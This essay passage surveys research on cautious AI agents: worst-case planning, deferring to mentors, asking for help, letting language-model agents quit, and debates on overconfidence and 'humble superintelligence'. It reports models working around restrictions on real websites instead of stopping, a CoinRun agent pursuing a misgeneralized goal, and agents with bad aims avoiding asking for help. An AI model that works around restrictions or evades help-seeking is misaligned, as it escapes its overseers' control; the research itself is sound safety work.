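Suppose similar plans are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A familiar plan has an estimate of 12 and a standard error of 1, so its corrected value is 11.8. A new plan has an estimate of 14 and a standard error of 6, so its corrected value is only 10.8. The familiar plan is now better, even without a penalty for uncertainty, because the new plan's less reliable estimate is corrected further toward the average.

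If a system makes this correction and then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation for the same errors, it counts those errors twice. Subtracting more makes sense if the system has reason to think its whole model is wrong, or if its designers want to avoid bad outcomes even when that makes the average outcome somewhat worse.

The correction also requires knowing what similar plans are worth, which is hard when there are few of them. The disappointment caused by the curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper's figures.

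### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent for settings where nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The agent considers many models of how the world works and gives each one a probability. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models.

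The coffee robot might have three models of the vase. It can reach past the vase quickly and risk breaking it, or work around it slowly. The table shows the expected reward for each option, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Probability | Reach past | Work around |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is trash | 80% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| It is an ordinary vase | 16% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| It is a family heirloom | 4% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
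| Average | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A robot that maximized its average reward would reach past the vase. At a level of 95%, Cohen and Hutter's agent considers the first two models and works around the vase, because the worst-case reward for doing so is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for reaching past it. At a level of 75%, the agent considers only the first model and reaches past the vase. Even at 95%, it ignores the possibility of an heirloom, so designers have to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before the agent may disregard it.

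The agent can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose an action for it. It is more likely to do this when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than its own worst case. In a new situation the worst case is often bad, so the agent tends to defer without a separate novelty detector.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls toward zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause any event below a chosen level of complexity, without having to say which events worry them. For example, if nobody has ever poured coffee into the toaster, the agent probably won't unless the mentor does it first.

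These guarantees assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This assumption is easy to satisfy with a big enough set of models, but then the calculations are generally impossible in practice.

### Can an agent learn safely by asking?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first shows that, without further assumptions, an agent must either ask for help constantly or, in the worst case, be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if its mentor could always avoid one.

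Their standard is strict because small risks add up. An agent that avoids catastrophe 99.9% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000. To be safe in the long run, the agent needs its total risk to approach zero, which is much harder than making the average risk small.

They then show that an agent can meet this standard if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn when catastrophes are impossible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. Their agent works as follows:

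1. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to choose an action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do.

Given enough time, the agent performs almost as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

The proof assumes local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a very similar one. For example, Plaut and colleagues say that a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of similarity that treated the two spots as very different.

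The agent may also need a lot of help before it can manage alone. Ignoring constant factors, the proof allows for about

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

requests over *T* steps, where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Over a million steps, this is about 32,000 requests (3%) with one feature and 530,000 (53%) with ten. Most real situations have more than ten.

Plaut acknowledges other limits. The agent has to measure similarity perfectly, which is unrealistic, and the mentor has to be available. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be reckless.

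### Asking too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents ask for help at the right time in CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the coin the player must reach is always at the far right of the level. The agent learns to go right, though it appears to have learned to get the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often jumps over it and keeps going.

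The agent could ask a second agent for help. The second agent had trained with the coin in random places, so it could act correctly. Asking improved the first agent's results, but when uncertainty about its next action triggered the requests, it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. Asking at random moments worked better than asking based on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as using a program designed to detect unusual images.

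The agent's internal signals seem to contain no information about the coin, so it probably couldn't respond to a danger involving the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. One received the game's images and had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal signals and had it ask 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges.

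Plaut describes a follow-up study in which the helper took over for the rest of the level. The more sophisticated novelty detectors again did no better than chance. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which made it most likely to get help when it was taking too long. With a 1% chance per step, an agent has asked for help by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 200 in 87%.

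This method works only because going to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall had killed the player, waiting for signs of failure would have been useless.

### Letting agents quit

When no mentor is available, an agent can stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that required software tools. One version of the instructions told the models that they could quit at any time. A more detailed version told them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut, who worked on the study, gives the average changes compared with instructions that didn't mention quitting:

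| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Told when they must quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Safety improved by 0.64 on average for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, a large gain for a few extra sentences of instructions, although some models lost more helpfulness than others. But the detailed instructions also reminded the models to think about safety, and the study didn't test a reminder that left out quitting. The tasks all came from one simulated test, so the loss of helpfulness could be greater in everyday work.

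Models don't reliably stop when they should. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Uncertainty may not have been the problem, because a model can recognize a restriction and carry on anyway. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims would avoid asking for help. He intends his methods to help train agents to cooperate, and doesn't expect the methods to catch agents that refuse to.

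### What caution costs

Caution can block useful ideas, since every invention is unfamiliar at first. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The usual reply is that a cautious system can test an idea safely before adopting it, as in the example with the new option. A cautious agent can also do better than the mentor it learns from. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

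But some ideas can't be tested safely. A new financial regulation may work in one town and cause a crisis when a whole country adopts it. In such cases caution has a real downside, and whether that downside is worth accepting depends on how bad and how permanent a failure would be.

Human supervisors also have limited time. If one person supervises 1,000 agents that each make 100 decisions an hour and ask for help with 1% of them, she will get 1,000 requests an hour. Plaut replies that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without some supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to use them unsupervised. He and Sarah Liaw have therefore studied an agent that has no mentor but can always fall back on a safe action. It explores situations close to those it knows and gradually learns where it can rely on its own decisions. Their proof assumes that results don't suddenly get much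 worse as situations become less familiar. A mentor may also be little help in an unprecedented situation, because it is new to her too.

Finally, stopping can do harm. A surgical robot that stops mid-operation may kill the patient. Designers can provide a better fallback, such as keeping the patient stable until a surgeon takes over. They can also have the system judge stopping by the same rule as its other options. If continuing has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 5, and stopping has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 8, subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives −10 for continuing and −16 for stopping, so the cautious choice is to continue.

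### Will capable systems correct their own overconfidence?

Participants in a LessWrong debate disagreed about whether overconfident AI is a serious danger. One side argued that an early, very capable AI system might help build an even more powerful one and wrongly be sure that the new system's design was safe. This could end in disaster even if the first system had good intentions.

The other side replied that a system capable of such work would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and lower its confidence. Overconfidence would also make it worse at research, because it would keep pursuing ideas that failed. On this view, overconfident systems aren't the ones to worry about.

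Defenders of the original claim answered that a system could be dangerous without being good at everything. One gave about a 30% chance that the first dangerous systems will be much worse than people at learning from their mistakes. Others noted that current models are overconfident and that AI companies don't always fix even easy problems. The critics agreed that a capable system might still make poor predictions where it had little data, but said this was different from being overconfident about everything.

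That concession matters because data are scarce in new situations. A system can learn from thousands of coding mistakes that it is too sure of its code, but it may get only one chance to find out whether a more powerful AI is safe. Corrections learned in familiar situations also don't always work in new ones. Temperature scaling learned on familiar images only partly fixed classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar ones. If a system shows the hard–easy effect, meaning it is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, lowering every probability by the same amount would make it even more underconfident on the easy ones.

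Feedback doesn't guarantee correction either. For 20 years, the financial professionals kept giving ranges that were too narrow. AI systems may learn faster than they did. Early failures might also warn developers before a system could do much damage, but it would be risky to count on this.

Even if a system were well calibrated, that might not be enough. Several participants worried that a system might correctly conclude that going ahead was unsafe, but its developers might then insist or retrain it to comply.

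### Humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that designers should make even a superintelligent AI humble, cautious and "multilateral", meaning it seeks support from people and other AI systems before it acts. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students but accepts that one of them could be right about a particular passage. In his view, the system should test its plans in small steps and often hold back from disruptive actions, even when it thinks they are for the best.

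Schwitzgebel's main argument is that letting anyone act on their own calculations increases risk. If 99% of people think a drastic action is harmful but one person can carry it out alone, whether it happens depends on the most enthusiastic person. Suppose, similarly, that ten AI systems are considering a harmful action and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent and any one of them can act alone, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If at least six have to agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. But copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement would provide much less protection. This is presumably one reason Schwitzgebel wants the system to consult people and AI systems with different designs.

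He also draws on Edmund Burke, who defended gradual change after the French Revolution because sudden change has consequences nobody can foresee. Several superintelligent systems would still face this problem, since each might be unable to predict what the others would do.

Schwitzgebel's other model is Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the world's natural patterns and letting things be. A Daoist superintelligence might see people the way a nature lover sees wild animals, and leave them alone even when they suffer. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that such a system might come to value natural beauty over what people want, or manage people without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. Seeking people's approval would guard against these problems better than detachment, because people could refuse.
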